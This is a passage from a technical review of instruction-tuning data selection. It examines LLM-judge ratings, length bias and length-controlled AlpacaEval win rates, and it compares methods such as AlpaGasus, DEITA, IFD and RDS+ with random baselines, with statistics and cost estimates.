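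Only one gap in the table is clearly larger than chance would produce. Mistral scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the longest responses than when trained on the full pool, a gap of more than three standard errors. Training on the longest responses also beat training on the highly rated pairs by 2.2 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. Training on the highly rated pairs beat training on the full pool by 1.5 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Every other gap within a row is smaller than one standard error.

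Averaged over the four rows, models trained on data selected with ChatGPT's ratings had a win rate 0.8 points higher than models trained on the full pool, a difference of about seven prompts. This is weak evidence of a small gain. The table also has no random baseline, so even a real gain might come from the smaller dataset or the different training settings.

### A different ranking on MT-Bench

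Zhao and colleagues also ran the models trained on Alpaca data on MT-Bench, whose scores run from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Full pool | Highest-rated 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.35 | 6.06 | 5.80 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 4.70 | 5.32 |

With Llama-2-13B, selecting data by ChatGPT's ratings raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 3.90% to 4.87% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.40 to 4.70. With Mistral, selecting by ratings raised both scores. Selecting the longest responses gave an AlpacaEval win rate 2.2 points higher than the ratings did, but a lower MT-Bench score.

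Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because MT-Bench has only 160 graded answers per model. If their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible for weak models, a drop of 0.7 would be about two standard errors. LMSYS found that MT-Bench could distinguish only 22.6% of pairs of leading models, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control. MT-Bench may do better with weak models, whose scores are far from the maximum.

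The benchmarks also test different skills. Half of MT-Bench's categories are coding, mathematics, reasoning and information extraction, and every question has a follow-up. A dataset that improves general answers could easily fail to help with these. Llama-2-13B scored 5.32 when trained on the 1,000 longest responses, so the dataset's small size doesn't explain the drop with that model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 random Alpaca pairs. That model scored 3.74 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 3.63 for the model trained on the highest-rated pairs. The difference is too small to show that selecting by rating did harm, but these results give no evidence that it helped. The model trained on the 1,000 pairs with the shortest responses scored only 1.78.

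### Why ChatGPT gave the longest responses low scores

ChatGPT did not simply favor length when it rated the Alpaca pool. It gave most of the 1,000 pairs with the longest responses a 3.5, below the 4.0 that more than half of all pairs received, and hardly any of them were among the 1,000 highest-rated pairs. Yet GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on these long-response pairs, both to those of the model trained on the full pool and to those of the model trained on highly rated pairs.

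Zhao and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge favors longer answers when it compares them, but favors other features when it scores training examples. One likely reason is that the rating prompt asked about accuracy, and a longer response has more room for mistakes. A three-paragraph essay with one wrong date should score lower for accuracy than the correct answer "George Washington", which can get a 5.0. But a judge comparing that essay with a single correct sentence on the same topic may well prefer the essay because it answers more of the question.

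The kind of task may also matter, since stories and poems are hard to judge by accuracy. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyzed the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples and found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions.

The ratings and comparisons differed in the judge and the texts judged, as well as in the format of the question. ChatGPT rated the responses in the pool, which text-davinci-003 wrote, while GPT-4 compared new answers by the trained models. A model could learn from a flawed essay to cover a topic in detail without learning the essay's errors. A response may therefore deserve a low rating and still be useful for training.

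### The length-controlled win rate

Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* has long carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models with longer outputs. The effect is large even for a single model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

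To calculate the length-controlled win rate, they first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins on prompt x) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δₓ / s) + ψ × γₓ)

Here logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the reference model.
- Δₓ is the length of the model's answer to prompt x minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
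- φ is the strength of the link between length and winning for this model.
- γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x for the reference model, which Dubois and colleagues estimate once from all the models on the leaderboard.
- ψ is how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

The tanh function flattens out for large values, so being three standard deviations longer helps hardly more than being two longer. The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts:

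length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γₓ)

Suppose a model has θ = −1.5, φ = 1 and ψ = 1, and the benchmark has only three prompts:

| Prompt | Δₓ / s | γₓ | Probability of winning | With the length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For prompt A, the sum inside the logistic function is −1.5 + 0.76 + 0.5 = −0.24, which gives a win probability of 0.44. Without the 0.76 for length, the sum is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. The model's answer to prompt C was shorter than the reference answer, so removing the length term raises its win probability on that prompt. Overall, the win rate falls from 25% to 19%.

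With the adjustment, asking a model for more detail changed its AlpacaEval score much less. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

A developer could still try to exploit the length correction by cutting answers to a few characters whenever they are worse than the reference. The regression may then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers and got a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. They then penalized large values of the length coefficient φ, which makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model itself. This reduced the length-controlled win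 rate to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

### What length control would do to these results

Zhao and colleagues report only raw win rates, but the length-controlled scores of similar models give a rough idea of how theirs would change. The original Alpaca-7B, whose answers averaged 396 characters, rose from 2.6% to 5.9% under length control. Falcon-7B-Instruct, at 478 characters, rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. Guanaco-13B, a weak model with much longer answers of 1,774 characters, fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

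If the Llama-2-7B models followed this pattern, the full-pool model and the model trained on highly rated pairs would gain a few points, while the model trained on the longest responses would stay near 3% and fall from first place to last. The Mistral model trained on the longest responses started further ahead and produced answers of only 937 characters, so it might keep its lead. These estimates extrapolate from a few leaderboard entries, and researchers have since reported length-controlled scores for data selected from other pools.

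The correction also has limits as a test of whether selection worked:

- It does not cover other features of style. Judges may favor lists, a confident tone or answers like their own, and a model can learn these from selected data without writing more. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include extra terms for such features, but the standard version has only length.
- It cannot tell padding from content. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the regression still attributes the advantage to length and removes it.
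- It depends on how a model's answers happen to vary. A model might write long answers on exactly the subjects it knows best. Prompt difficulty accounts for some of this, but γₓ describes the reference model's difficulties, not the trained model's.

### Bias or substance?

Bias toward length is hard to measure because length and quality usually change together. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two ways to measure it. One is to pad an answer without adding information, but padding may also make the answer less fluent. The other is to compare natural answers of different lengths, but these may also differ in quality.

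Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that the judge mainly rewards information. Three copies of GPT-4's answer pasted together had a win rate below 50% against a single copy. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. But when they asked for thorough coverage of the topic, answers got longer and won more often.

Human raters also compared the answers, and their judgments cast some doubt on length control. The table gives win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

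| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate was within about 5 points of the human figure in every row, while the length-controlled rate was off by 7 to 24 points. People did prefer the longer answers. This is compatible with the length-controlled rate's higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, because Dubois and colleagues designed the metric to compare different models while ignoring how much a prompt makes them write, and Hu and colleagues varied only the prompt. A length-controlled score may rank models well and still be a poor estimate of how often people would prefer one answer over another.

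Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer whose length falls in the same 200-word band. They applied this method to the Tülu 2 models before and after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. The training had made these models' answers longer. Under the ordinary AlpacaEval comparison, it raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7B model and 8.3 for the 70B model. With references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained, although the 7B model lost about a third of its gain.

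A judge's preference for more informative answers becomes a problem when the information is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a benchmark where the more informative answer was worse in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when that share was 50%.

Zhao and colleagues published two models' plans for a five-day tour of Switzerland. The model trained on the full pool sent the traveler to the same cities twice and named few things to do there. The model trained on the longest responses gave a varied plan with museums, boat trips and cable cars, but it also recommended a cheese that doesn't exist.

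### Comparisons at equal length

Zhao and colleagues ran several tests of whether their models won only because they wrote longer answers. The simplest doubled the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. For their best Llama-2-7B model, the average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but the win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is a weak test because only answers that hit the old limit could grow, and an answer that long from a model like this is probably stuck in repetition. The result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo doesn't reward endless text, which is unsurprising.

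Another test prevented the Llama-2-7B models trained on the full pool and on highly rated pairs from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Their answers became about as long as those of the model trained on the longest responses, and the judges still preferred that model's answers. But the test was unfair to the first two models, because a model forced to continue after it has finished tends to ramble.

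The third test instead used prompts to control the length of answers from Mistral models. When Zhao and colleagues asked the full-pool model for a given number of paragraphs, its answers averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on the longest responses. When they told the longest-response model to use as few words as possible, its answers averaged 158 tokens, against 143 for the model trained on highly rated pairs. The longest-response model won both comparisons. This is the best evidence that it had learned something besides length, but it comes from one base model, and none of the prompts they tried worked on Llama-2-7B.

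These comparisons used two judges, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, which agreed on the winner each time. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's models, but they could still come from a preference for detail that both judges share.

People also preferred the longest-response model to the full-pool model. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 votes on answers to 100 prompts, after telling the voters to ignore length, and 71.0% favored the longest-response model. Votes on the same prompt aren't independent, but even with only 100 independent votes, the margin of error would be about 9 points. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the voters may not have been able to ignore length, and the two models had different training settings. The study didn't include the model trained on pairs that ChatGPT rated highly, so it can't show whether people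 would prefer the longest-response model to that one.

Rewriting the responses had a larger effect than either way of choosing them. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT criticize each of the 1,000 longest responses and write a better version, such as one with more detail or bullet points. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00% with Llama-2-7B, and from 7.13% to 11.74% with Mistral. Both gains are more than two and a half standard errors. The Llama-2-7B model's answers became slightly shorter, so length cannot explain its improvement, which could come from better content or from a ChatGPT-like style that GPT-4 Turbo favors.

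### Shen's comparison with random data

Shen ran a similar experiment with Llama-2-7B, but used the same training settings throughout and included a random baseline. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to about 1,030 prompts. The table gives winning scores, where 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses.

| Pool | Pairs kept | Highest-rated against random | Longest against random | Longest against highest-rated |
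|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| Evol-Instruct | 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Selecting data by ChatGPT's ratings beat random selection in four of five cases, by margins similar to those in the AlpaGasus experiment. Selecting the longest responses beat random selection in every case, and by larger margins. It also beat selecting by ratings, with the smallest advantage on Evol-Instruct, at about 61 more wins than losses.

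The pattern may depend on how short the pool's responses are. Most Alpaca responses are brief, so picking the longest changes the data a great deal, whereas Evol-Instruct responses are already longer. Gondara and colleagues found that selecting UltraFeedback's chat-model answers by a judge's 1-to-5 ratings mostly beat selecting them by length, although truncation had damaged their longest examples.

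Shen checked for length bias by reading 50 comparisons that the longest-response model had won against the full-pool model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful. GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed in only four cases. However, Shen looked only at wins and read GPT-4's explanations while judging the answers, which could have influenced the judgments.

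Tests without an LLM judge are more informative, because a judge's preference for long answers can't affect the scores. On the seven tests in Shen's main average, which include MMLU and BBH, the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses averaged 49.9. Training on the pairs ChatGPT rated highest gave 48.1, only 0.2 points more than the 47.9 from random pairs. Training on the full pool gave 46.2, and the base model scored 47.4 without this training. The longest responses beat both the highly rated and the random pairs on all seven tests, although BBH alone accounted for over two-fifths of the lead over the highly rated pairs.

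### The number of words a model learns from

Long responses might be better training data simply because they give a model more words to learn from. Instruction tuning usually trains a model to predict only the response, so a thousand long responses provide much more training text than a thousand random ones. Comparisons with equal numbers of prompt-response pairs therefore give the longest responses an advantage. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, partly controlled for this by giving each model the same total number of tokens, counting both prompts and responses.

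They tested four ways of sorting examples: total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, the rarity of the response's words, and the response ratio:

response ratio = tokens in the response / tokens in the prompt

For each measure, they split the data into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B on each group from two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, for 48 runs in total. The main outcome was perplexity on held-out examples, which is calculated without a judge and is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the correct text.

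The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Examples with a high ratio gave lower perplexity for both models and both datasets, while the other measures were less consistent. On FLAN, for instance, examples with medium similarity between prompt and response did better than those with the highest. About half of the examples with the highest response ratios were in that middle group. When Necula and colleagues removed them and sorted the rest again, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio.

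These results support the view that longer responses are useful for reasons unrelated to a judge's preferences. But they provide little evidence about the long answers that AlpacaEval rewards. In Natural Instructions, the median response was 9 tokens in the high-ratio group and 1 token in the others. In FLAN, the medians were 24.5 and 3. The comparison was mostly between a sentence and a label such as "positive", so it doesn't show whether a 400-word response is better than a 100-word one.

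The groups also had very different numbers of response tokens to learn from, even though their token totals were equal. Judging by the medians, responses made up roughly 36% of the tokens in a typical high-ratio FLAN example and 3% in the others. The high-ratio group probably did better largely because it had many more response tokens. That would explain why long responses help, but it would not mean they are better per token.

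Necula and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 score answers to 100 held-out prompts, with instructions not to reward length unless the task required it. The high-ratio groups tended to score well, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Every run used the same random seed and only a 10% sample of the training data, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. It also didn't test data selected by a judge's ratings. A direct test would compare training sets of highly rated, long, and randomly chosen responses, each with the same total number of response tokens.

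## Tests against random selection, across pools, sizes and benchmarks

Many selection methods beat training on the full pool, but far fewer reliably beat a random subset of the same size. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four methods with random subsets of four pools, and only DEITA beat them on AlpacaEval throughout. Selection did even worse in studies with pools of a million pairs or more. However, these studies did not test prompted judges like the one AlpaGasus used, so they are only indirect evidence about judge-based filters.

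### Two parts of a gain over the full pool

A selected subset's gain over the full pool has two parts:

selected − full = (selected − random) + (random − full)

Each word stands for the benchmark score of a model trained on that data, and the random subset is the same size as the selected one. The first bracket is the effect of selecting data with the judge, and the second is the effect of training on less data, which doesn't require a judge.

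Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, test a method that favors examples that help a model with related tasks when placed in its prompt. They trained Mistral-7B on medical questions and tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model scored 34.3% after training on the full pool, 37.0% after training on a random 30% of it, and 39.5% after training on the 30% their method selected. Using less data therefore accounted for 2.7 points of the 5.2-point gain, and selection accounted for the other 2.5.

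Training on less data can also lower scores. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama3-8B on OpenHermes2.5, a pool of about a million pairs. The model averaged 57.2 on the paper's benchmarks when trained on the full pool, compared with 53.0 when trained on random subsets of 10,000 pairs. With a pool like that, a method could choose good examples and still score lower than training on the full pool.

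In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, random subsets of smaller pools often beat the full pool. They say they hadn't tuned the training settings for the full pools, which may explain some of this. Beating an untuned full-pool model is therefore weak evidence that a judge chose the data well.

### What a fair random baseline needs

Comparing a selection method with a single random draw is not enough, because scores vary from draw to draw. Xia and colleagues drew five random subsets of 10,000 from OpenHermes2.5, and the Llama3-8B models trained on them had averages from 51.6 to 54.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If a selection method varies as much between runs, the gap between one run of it and one random run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that the method is better. Scores on single benchmarks varied more. On HumanEval,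 which tests Python coding, five draws from another pool gave scores from 43.9 to 51.9.

With only one random draw, a failed training run can also go unnoticed. In Han and Huang's medical test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3% on the medical part of MMLU after training on the full pool, but only 45.7% after training on a random 30%. It is hard to see why training on a random sample of the same pool would lower the score on multiple-choice questions by 26 points. More draws would show whether that baseline was unusually weak.

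When a pool combines several sources, the result of random selection also depends on how many examples come from each source. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a pool of 5.8 million pairs, 71% of them from one dataset, Open Orca. They drew some random subsets in proportion to the sources' sizes and others with equal numbers from each source, as far as the supply allowed. With 10,000 pairs from a 200,000-pair sample of this pool, models trained on the proportional subsets had an AlpacaEval 1 win rate of 18.4%, compared with 33.2% for the balanced ones. A filter that happened to favor the smaller chat datasets could therefore gain many points over a proportional random baseline even if its choices were unrelated to response quality.

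Both models also need the same training settings, which need to suit both datasets. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. They tried 16 combinations of settings, with two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes. GPT-4o compared the models' answers on three sets of prompts. With Llama-2-7B, some settings favored the longest responses on all three sets, and others favored LIMA on all three. Neither dataset was selected by a judge, but the problem applies to any comparison of training data.

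A change of settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets because it may help one more than the other. With Mistral-7B, one change improved the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses by 129 wins to 45 on the Koala prompts, but improved the model trained on LIMA by only 92 to 81.

These effects can be much larger than the usual gains from selection. With Llama-2-7B and LIMA, one setting won 146 and lost 27 of 180 prompts against another, a winning score of 1.66, compared with the roughly 1.10 that AlpaGasus typically scored against its own random control.

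The best settings for Llama-2-7B used 15 passes over the data, but seven of the ten earlier studies that Moon and colleagues list for this model and dataset size used three. With 1,000 examples and a common batch size of 128, three passes update the model's weights only about 24 times, so many published comparisons may be between undertrained models. Moon and colleagues recommend reporting the best result found for each dataset. By that standard, the longest Alpaca responses still seemed better than LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

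### Four methods and four pools

Diddee and Ippolito trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from Alpaca, Dolly, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. They tested more than 60 configurations on four benchmarks.

Two of the selection methods depended on ChatGPT's ratings. One kept the pairs that GPT-3.5 rated highest, as in AlpaGasus, and the other was DEITA, with its trained scorer and similarity rule. Another method kept the longest responses. The fourth, Cherry, used a score called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD:

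IFD = average loss on the response given the instruction / average loss on the response alone

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token, so it is high when the response is hard to predict. If the loss is 1.5 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, IFD is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. A value near 1 means the instruction hardly helped the model predict the response. Cherry first trains a model on about 1,000 varied examples, then scores the pool with it and keeps the pairs with the highest IFD, without asking any model whether a response is good.

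For AlpacaEval, Diddee and Ippolito directly compared each model trained on selected data with models trained on random subsets of the same size from the same pool. They drew three random subsets for each comparison and used a length-controlled win rate, where a result above 50% favors selection. To save money, they used only 300 of the 805 prompts.

Only DEITA beat random selection in every configuration, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 pairs but the worst with 10,000, so a developer who chose a method by testing at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger size.

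Some of this inconsistency is probably chance. With 300 clear-cut verdicts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.9 points. A winning score of 1.10, like AlpaGasus's, equals a win rate of 55%. A method whose true win rate is 55% would fall below 50% in about 4% of tests, and in at least one of 12 independent tests about 40% of the time. An occasional loss to random selection is therefore compatible with a modest real advantage.

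Selection is also unlikely to make much difference on Dolly at the largest subset size. A selected subset of 10,000 pairs is two-thirds of Dolly's 15,000, so it shares about 6,700 pairs with a typical random subset of the same size.

DEITA may have done better than direct ratings because its scores are finer or because it avoids near-duplicates. Diddee and Ippolito didn't test these two features separately. The choice of judge doesn't explain the difference, because ChatGPT produced both the direct ratings and the ratings behind DEITA's scorer.

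They also trained models on "strict random" subsets, which contained only pairs that none of the four methods had chosen. These models did worse than all the others in most evaluations. The pairs that no method chose therefore seem to be less useful, even though most of the methods don't reliably beat an ordinary random sample.

The results depended heavily on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU but competitive when scores were averaged over seven tests with answer keys. On LLMBar, where a model must recognize which of two responses follows an instruction, models trained on the full pools beat those trained on selected or random subsets. LLMBar's natural set has only 100 items, so small gaps there aren't reliable, but the full pools were consistently ahead.

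### Why AlpacaEval and IFEval disagree

Among the models trained on selected data, AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy were almost unrelated at 1,000 pairs, and the relationship was close to negative at 10,000. DEITA did well on both benchmarks at the smallest budget, but at larger budgets a method's success on one benchmark did not reliably predict success on the other.

The two benchmarks may diverge because training data that teaches a model to add examples and explanations could easily raise its win rate and also make it exceed IFEval's word limits more often.

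Noise can produce weak correlations too. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of variation in each benchmark's scores that would persist in a repeat of the experiment, then:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If the true correlation is 0.8 but only 40% of the variation on each benchmark is real, the expected observed correlation is 0.32. Such noise shrinks a correlation toward zero and doesn't make it negative on average, but with so few models, a slightly negative result could still be due to chance.

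The win rates appear to be measured against models trained on random data from the same pool, while IFEval accuracy is absolute. If one pool is better than another for teaching models to follow precise requirements, every model trained on it gets a higher IFEval score, but not necessarily a higher win rate.

Random subsets were competitive on IFEval as well, so Diddee and Ippolito's results give little support for a general improvement in following instructions.

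They repeated the experiments with LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. IFEval scores from these runs didn't predict those from full training. The LoRA runs also had more passes over the data and a higher length limit, so LoRA may not be the only cause of the mismatch. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the UltraFeedback experiment, which also trained few weights.

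### What selection costs

The table gives Diddee and Ippolito's estimates in US dollars. They assumed rented hardware with eight GPUs at about $8 an hour, plus OpenAI's charges for GPT-3.5.

| Pool | GPT-3.5 ratings | DEITA | Cherry | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
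| Evol-Instruct (about 200,000) | 50.00 | 130.00 | 427.00 | 216.00 |

Diddee and Ippolito conclude that selection often costs more than training on everything. That is true of Cherry on all four pools and of DEITA on three, but on every pool the GPT-3.5 ratings cost less than full training.

The developer still has to train on the selected pairs, however. If rating one pair costs c and training on one pair costs t, selecting n pairs from a pool of N saves money only when:

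c / t < 1 − n / N

On Alpaca, c / t is 12.66 / 15.60, or 0.81, so the filter saves money only if it keeps less than 19% of the pool. AlpaGasus kept 18% and would barely have broken even. The result depends heavily on the price of the ratings. SelectIT estimates that having ChatGPT rate a version of the same pool would cost $52, more than three times the cost of training here.

Judging has become cheaper for developers willing to switch judge models. Moon and colleagues spent $11.25 on one set of GPT-4o comparisons, and a similar set cost $1.44 with GPT-4o-mini, although the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.56. If rating Alpaca cost an eighth of what it did in 2024 and training costs had not changed, a filter could keep up to about 90% of the pool and still save money. Cheaper computing would reduce that saving because training on the full pool would cost less.

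Paying for ratings also makes more financial sense for larger models, because each pair costs more to train on while the ratings cost the same. A developer can reuse the ratings for later models. For small models trained once, selecting by score is rarely cheaper than using a random subset.

### Self-rating methods on a million pairs

Xia and colleagues used two large pools, OpenHermes2.5 and about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat. They left out methods that need an external model to score the data, including AlpaGasus and DEITA, because of the cost. Their results therefore apply only to methods that use the model being trained, a close relative of it, or no model.

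The cost of rating these pools with GPT-3.5 may not have been prohibitive. A million pairs would have cost about $250 at Diddee and Ippolito's rate for Alpaca, or about $1,000 at the SelectIT team's rate. The actual cost would be higher because the responses in these pools are longer, but one of the methods that Xia and colleagues did run used eight A100 GPUs for five to seven days.

SelectIT was the only method they tested that asks a model to rate responses. The table compares it with five random draws, each of 10,000 pairs. Each figure is an average over BBH, school mathematics, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, with IFEval counted twice, once under strict marking and once under loose marking.

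| Pool and base model | SelectIT | Random, average | Random, range | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes2.5, Qwen2-7B | 58.0 | 58.1 | 57.0–59.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes2.5, Llama3-8B | 51.8 | 53.0 | 51.6–54.0 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.7 | 59.2 | 58.5–59.6 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 51.2 | 53.4 | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 |

SelectIT scored below the random average in all four cases, and below the worst random draw in one. Besides the larger pools, smaller models may help explain why it did worse than in its original tests. Those tests relied heavily on a 70B judge, while Xia and colleagues used models of 8B or smaller.

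Across six methods, two pools and two base models, selection beat the best of five random draws in 5 of 24 cases. If selection made no difference, it would have a one-in-six chance of coming first in each case, so the expected number is 4. Selection did worse than the worst draw in 10 cases, so these methods seem more likely to harm a model than to help it.

Xia and colleagues also tested for significance and found no method significantly better than random. These tests are less informative than the ranges because they seem to pool scores from very different benchmarks. ZIP, which favors data that compresses poorly, averaged 60.5 on WildChat with Qwen2 and beat all five random draws, but its p-value was 0.31. When MMLU scores are near 68 and IFEval scores near 40, a pooled test can easily miss a consistent gain of a point or two.

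They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. Sorting the pool into topic clusters and choosing within each raised the average result with one quality score by 3 to 5 points. But it changed SelectIT's results by at most 0.2 points, so there is only weak evidence that the conclusion applies to ratings.

Xia and colleagues got better results with Llama3 from a simpler method, which grouped examples into clusters and selected by length within each. Average scores were 56.2 when selecting from OpenHermes2.5 and 55.5 from WildChat, both higher than every random draw. With Qwen2, the method did no better than random selection. None of these benchmarks uses an LLM judge.

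### IFD and RDS+ on 5.8 million pairs

Ivison and colleagues asked whether selection methods still work on pools as large as those used for open models. They gathered all the source data for Tülu 2, an open model from 2023, including what its developers had cut. None of the methods they tested used a prompted judge, but their results with IFD matter for judge-based selection because they show how far an AlpacaEval gain can diverge from performance on other tests.

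The most successful method, RDS+, looks for training examples that resemble the tasks a developer cares about. It starts with a small set of query examples, such as 50 AlpacaEval prompts with responses, and works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each example and produces a vector hᵢ for every token. RDS+ averages these with weights wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L), where L is the number of tokens. Later tokens count more because the model has read more of the text by then. For three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.
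2. RDS+ computes the cosine similarity between every query example and every example in the pool.
3. The query examples take turns, each adding the most similar example not yet chosen, until the dataset is full. When there are several target benchmarks, the benchmarks take turns too.

The table gives AlpacaEval 1 win rates and averages over seven benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. The base model is Llama 2 7B, and the random subsets are balanced across sources. In the first two rows, RDS+ selected a separate dataset for each benchmark.

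| Pairs selected | Random: AlpacaEval | Random: average | IFD: AlpacaEval | IFD: average | RDS+: AlpacaEval | RDS+: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 200,000 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 45.9 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 46.4 |
| 10,000 of 5.8 million | 29.0 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 35.8 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| 326,000 of 5.8 million | 43.2 | 47.5 | 57.4 | 35.7 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

IFD raised AlpacaEval by 13 to 16 points over random selection but lowered the average in every row. In the first row, the AlpacaEval gain is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other six benchmarks averaged 37.5 for IFD and 43.7 for random data. Someone choosing by AlpacaEval alone would have picked the IFD data, even though it did worse on most of the other tests.

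The source of the data probably explains much of this. IFD selected an unusually large share of ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Training on such data tends to improve AlpacaEval scores.

Not all of the decline reflects lost ability. In the last row, IFD scored 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 87.9 for random data. SQuAD's scoring compares the words in a model's answer with those in a short correct answer, so a correct answer inside a long sentence scores badly. But MMLU also fell, from 51.5 to 45.7, and verbosity is a less obvious explanation for that drop.

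RDS+ improved both AlpacaEval and the average, but it had an advantage over the other methods because it used examples similar to the test questions. When Ivison and colleagues replaced these with prompts from WildChat, the average with 326,000 pairs was 47.8, close to the 47.5 for random data. Prompts from Arena-Hard raised the average to 50.4, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 59.4%.

Selecting data with Arena-Hard queries gave a general improvement on the older pool but mainly a leaderboard improvement on a newer one. With 939,000 pairs from the data behind Tülu 3 and a Llama 3.1 8B base model, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 84.5%, from 72.4% with balanced random data, but lowered the average over all seven benchmarks from 74.7 to 67.3.

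Some methods also did worse with a larger pool. IFD's average fell by almost 3 points when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million pairs. One likely reason is that the 10,000 pairs selected from a larger pool have more extreme scores. If a score measures usefulness imperfectly, many of the examples with extreme scores may have scored highly for reasons unrelated to usefulness. An LLM judge's ratings could have the same problem, but these experiments didn't test that.

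Computing the vectors used for selection from the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours on an H100 graphics processor, while training on 10,000 pairs took about half an hour. For the same total computation, RDS+ outperformed random selection only when it selected roughly 326,000 pairs or more.

### Baselines in studies from 2026

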